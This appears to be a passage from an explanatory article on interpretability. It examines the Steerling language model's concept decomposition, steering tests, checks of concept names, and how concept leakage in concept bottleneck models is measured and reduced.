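The first part, k, adds up the contributions of named concepts. Each concept has a learned list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, u, does the same for concepts the model discovers without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The model has about 33,700 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. Because the last layer is linear, each word's logit is the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

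A state with two numbers is enough to show how much this exactness establishes. Let h = (3, 2), and suppose the logit of "goal" is the sum of the two numbers, 5. The first row below uses a sensible embedding for "sports", the only active named concept, which gives k = (2, 0). The second uses an arbitrary embedding, which gives k = (−1, 4). Both rows have u = (0.5, 1).

| Embedding of "sports" | Named | Unnamed | Residual | Total |
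|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Arbitrary | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Both sums are exact because the residual makes up the difference. The expression k + u + (h − k − u) equals h whatever the concepts are, so unless someone edits a concept, a finished model would give the same logits without its concept layer. Nativeness is therefore weaker here than in the crow formula, which computes the label from the concepts alone.

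Agreement also depends on whether the residual stays fixed after an edit. If it does, removing the sensible "sports" contribution lowers the logit from 5 to 3, as predicted. If the model recalculated the residual, the logit would return to 5.

Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual could make the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, they randomly drop part of the residual during training and train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss. They then measure the concepts' share of the prediction:

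share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This share was 85% after the main training run, 88% after further training and 89% in the version that follows instructions. But it counts unnamed concepts as explained, and the later versions use up to 128 unnamed concepts for each word and only 32 named ones. The formula also doesn't measure whether the names are right. In the small example, the sensible embedding gets 70% and the arbitrary one gets 90%.

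The remaining 11% may be important. Removing the residual would raise the share to 100% by construction, but doing so in a trial with a smaller model reduced ability so much that the researchers kept the residual.

### Testing edits by steering

Steering means pushing the model towards a concept while it writes. Madsen and colleagues steer by adding the concept's embedding to the model's internal state several layers before the concept layer. Later layers can transform the added embedding in complicated ways, so the exact sum does not predict the result.

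After the main training run, about a third of concepts never became active, however strong the push. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the intervention being out of distribution, and they added four short training phases in which the model practised responding to it. A language model then judged the resulting texts on two scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
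| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The added training made steering a familiar intervention, which improved validity. But it also rewarded the model for writing words typical of a concept whenever someone injected that concept, so successful steering afterwards is poor evidence of what the concept's activation means without steering.

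### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues built their concept library before training Steerling. Language models tagged millions of text passages, and a clustering procedure merged the tags into concepts with short names. A study with human participants then tested whether the names made sense.

Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages tagged with a concept. If "goalkeeper" makes up 1% of the words in football passages and 0.01% of all words, it is 100 times as common there and ranks high on the list. Annotators proposed names for 100 such lists, and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several names from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from:

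| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the library's names describe the tagged passages, but not evidence about Steerling, because the word lists came from the passages rather than the model's own variables. The ratings would be the same even if the model had learned nothing.

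Another measure does test the model itself. For each concept in a random sample, Madsen and colleagues found the words whose logits the concept's embedding raises most, then asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well those words matched the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.73 after the main training run and 3.81 in the final version.

The judge's error rate is unknown, so part of the original problem remains. Researchers cannot get that rate from the human study, because its participants rated words from the passages. But the problem is less serious than with a saliency map, because the word list follows exactly from the model's weights and anyone can read it and disagree with the judge. Researchers could also calibrate the judge by giving it deliberately wrong names, as they did with people.

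Even a perfect judge would see only the output side of a concept, the words it promotes. The list of these words does not show which texts activate the concept or what else the size of the activation encodes.

### A "sports" score that also encodes gender

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this gap with an example of concept leakage, a fault that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. A variable named "sports" might also contain information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the variable's name would describe only part of the information it contains.

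Suppose the "sports" activation is 0 for other topics, 0.8 for texts about men's sport and 1.0 for texts about women's sport. It contributes 10 times its value to the logit of "she", and other named concepts contribute −9. The logit of "he" is 0. The model gives "she" a logit of −1 in texts about men's sport and +1 in those about women's sport, so it chooses the right pronoun in both cases.

This variable passes every causal test. It contributes directly to the output. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 should add 2 to the logit of "she", and it does. Both values occur in ordinary texts, so the edit is in-distribution. Coverage is complete because the residual is zero. Thresholding the variable at 0.5 detects sports with perfect accuracy, and if the embedding raises "match" and "league" more than "she", the judge will approve the name. The variable fails only the interpretation condition, and the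 tests of that condition did not detect the failure.

A person who corrects concepts would notice the effect. People usually mark a concept as present in a CBM by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its values (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). If half of all texts are about sport, and half of those are about women, the 95th percentile is 1.0. Confirming that a text about men's sport is about sport would then change the pronoun to "she".

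Steerling's training offers some protection against such leakage. The model learns to match its activations to the concept labels, and early in training it often received the labelled values in place of its own. Madsen and colleagues explain that this substitution stops the language task from adding extra information to the activations. But they reduced the substitution to half of the cases during the main run and then dropped it. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but this would not stop one named concept from carrying information that belongs to another.

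### Measuring leakage

The sports example suggests a direct measure, which is to compare what the score reveals with what the true concept reveals. Alshami and colleagues use a formula of this kind from Parisini and colleagues, called concept-to-label leakage:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(cᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y. I(cᵢ, y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's score cᵢ removes, and I(cᵢ*, y) is how much the true concept cᵢ* removes. Suppose the label is the pronoun, and "he" and "she" are equally common in texts on sport and on other topics. The true concept, whether a text is about sport, then removes none of the uncertainty. The score reveals the pronoun in the half of texts that are about sport, so it removes half of the uncertainty, and the leakage is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

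The formula measures only information about the label. If the task were to name the sport, and gender carried no information about the sport, the same score would have zero leakage even though it still revealed gender.

Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in CBMs that pass only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, and more in those that pass graded scores. The effect is clearest on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 part concepts to distinguish them. A predictor given the true concepts is right about 12% of the time. The yes-or-no CBMs reached 9% to 10%, while the graded CBMs reached 71% to 75%. All of them predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so concept accuracy does not reveal that most of the graded CBMs' success comes from information outside the named concepts. This comparison, like the one-concept experiment of Margeloiu and colleagues,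 needs no attribution method.

Almudévar and colleagues trace the fault to the training objective. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns scores that predict each concept, but the objective doesn't prevent a score from also encoding other information about the image. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

Their remedy, MCBM, adds a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise that hides small differences. For the sports score, this would push the values for men's and women's sport together. They tested the method on MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, where the task is to name the object's shape. They left the arm's horizontal and vertical positions out of the concepts, and treated only the horizontal position as relevant to the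 task. The first two columns give the share of uncertainty about each position that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal:

| Model | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Shapes named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| CEM (several numbers per concept) | 43.2% | 15.5% | 100.0% |
| AR-CBM (yes-or-no concepts) | 28.2% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
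| MCBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| MCBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

All the concept models predicted their concepts perfectly. AR-CBM's scores still contain extra information, but the model converts them to yes or no before predicting the shape, so that information cannot help the prediction. Its accuracy is close to that of MCBM with the strong penalty, which suggests that the concepts alone support only about 24% accuracy.

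Unlike concept-to-label leakage, this measure can detect information unrelated to the task, such as the vertical position. But a researcher must first suspect that specific information is present, such as gender in the sports score, and have labels for it. The results also vary widely between datasets. On the CUB bird photographs, the average for omitted attributes was below 5% for every model, and the ordinary CBM scored no better than a network trained without concepts.

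A penalty against leakage does not guarantee that a model is free of it. When Alshami and colleagues trained their own MCBM on PartImageNet, its class accuracy was 72%, about six times what the true concepts support. Its concept accuracy on CUB was 72%, compared with about 96% in the original paper. The original experiments show that the strength of the penalty matters a lot, so different training settings may explain both results.
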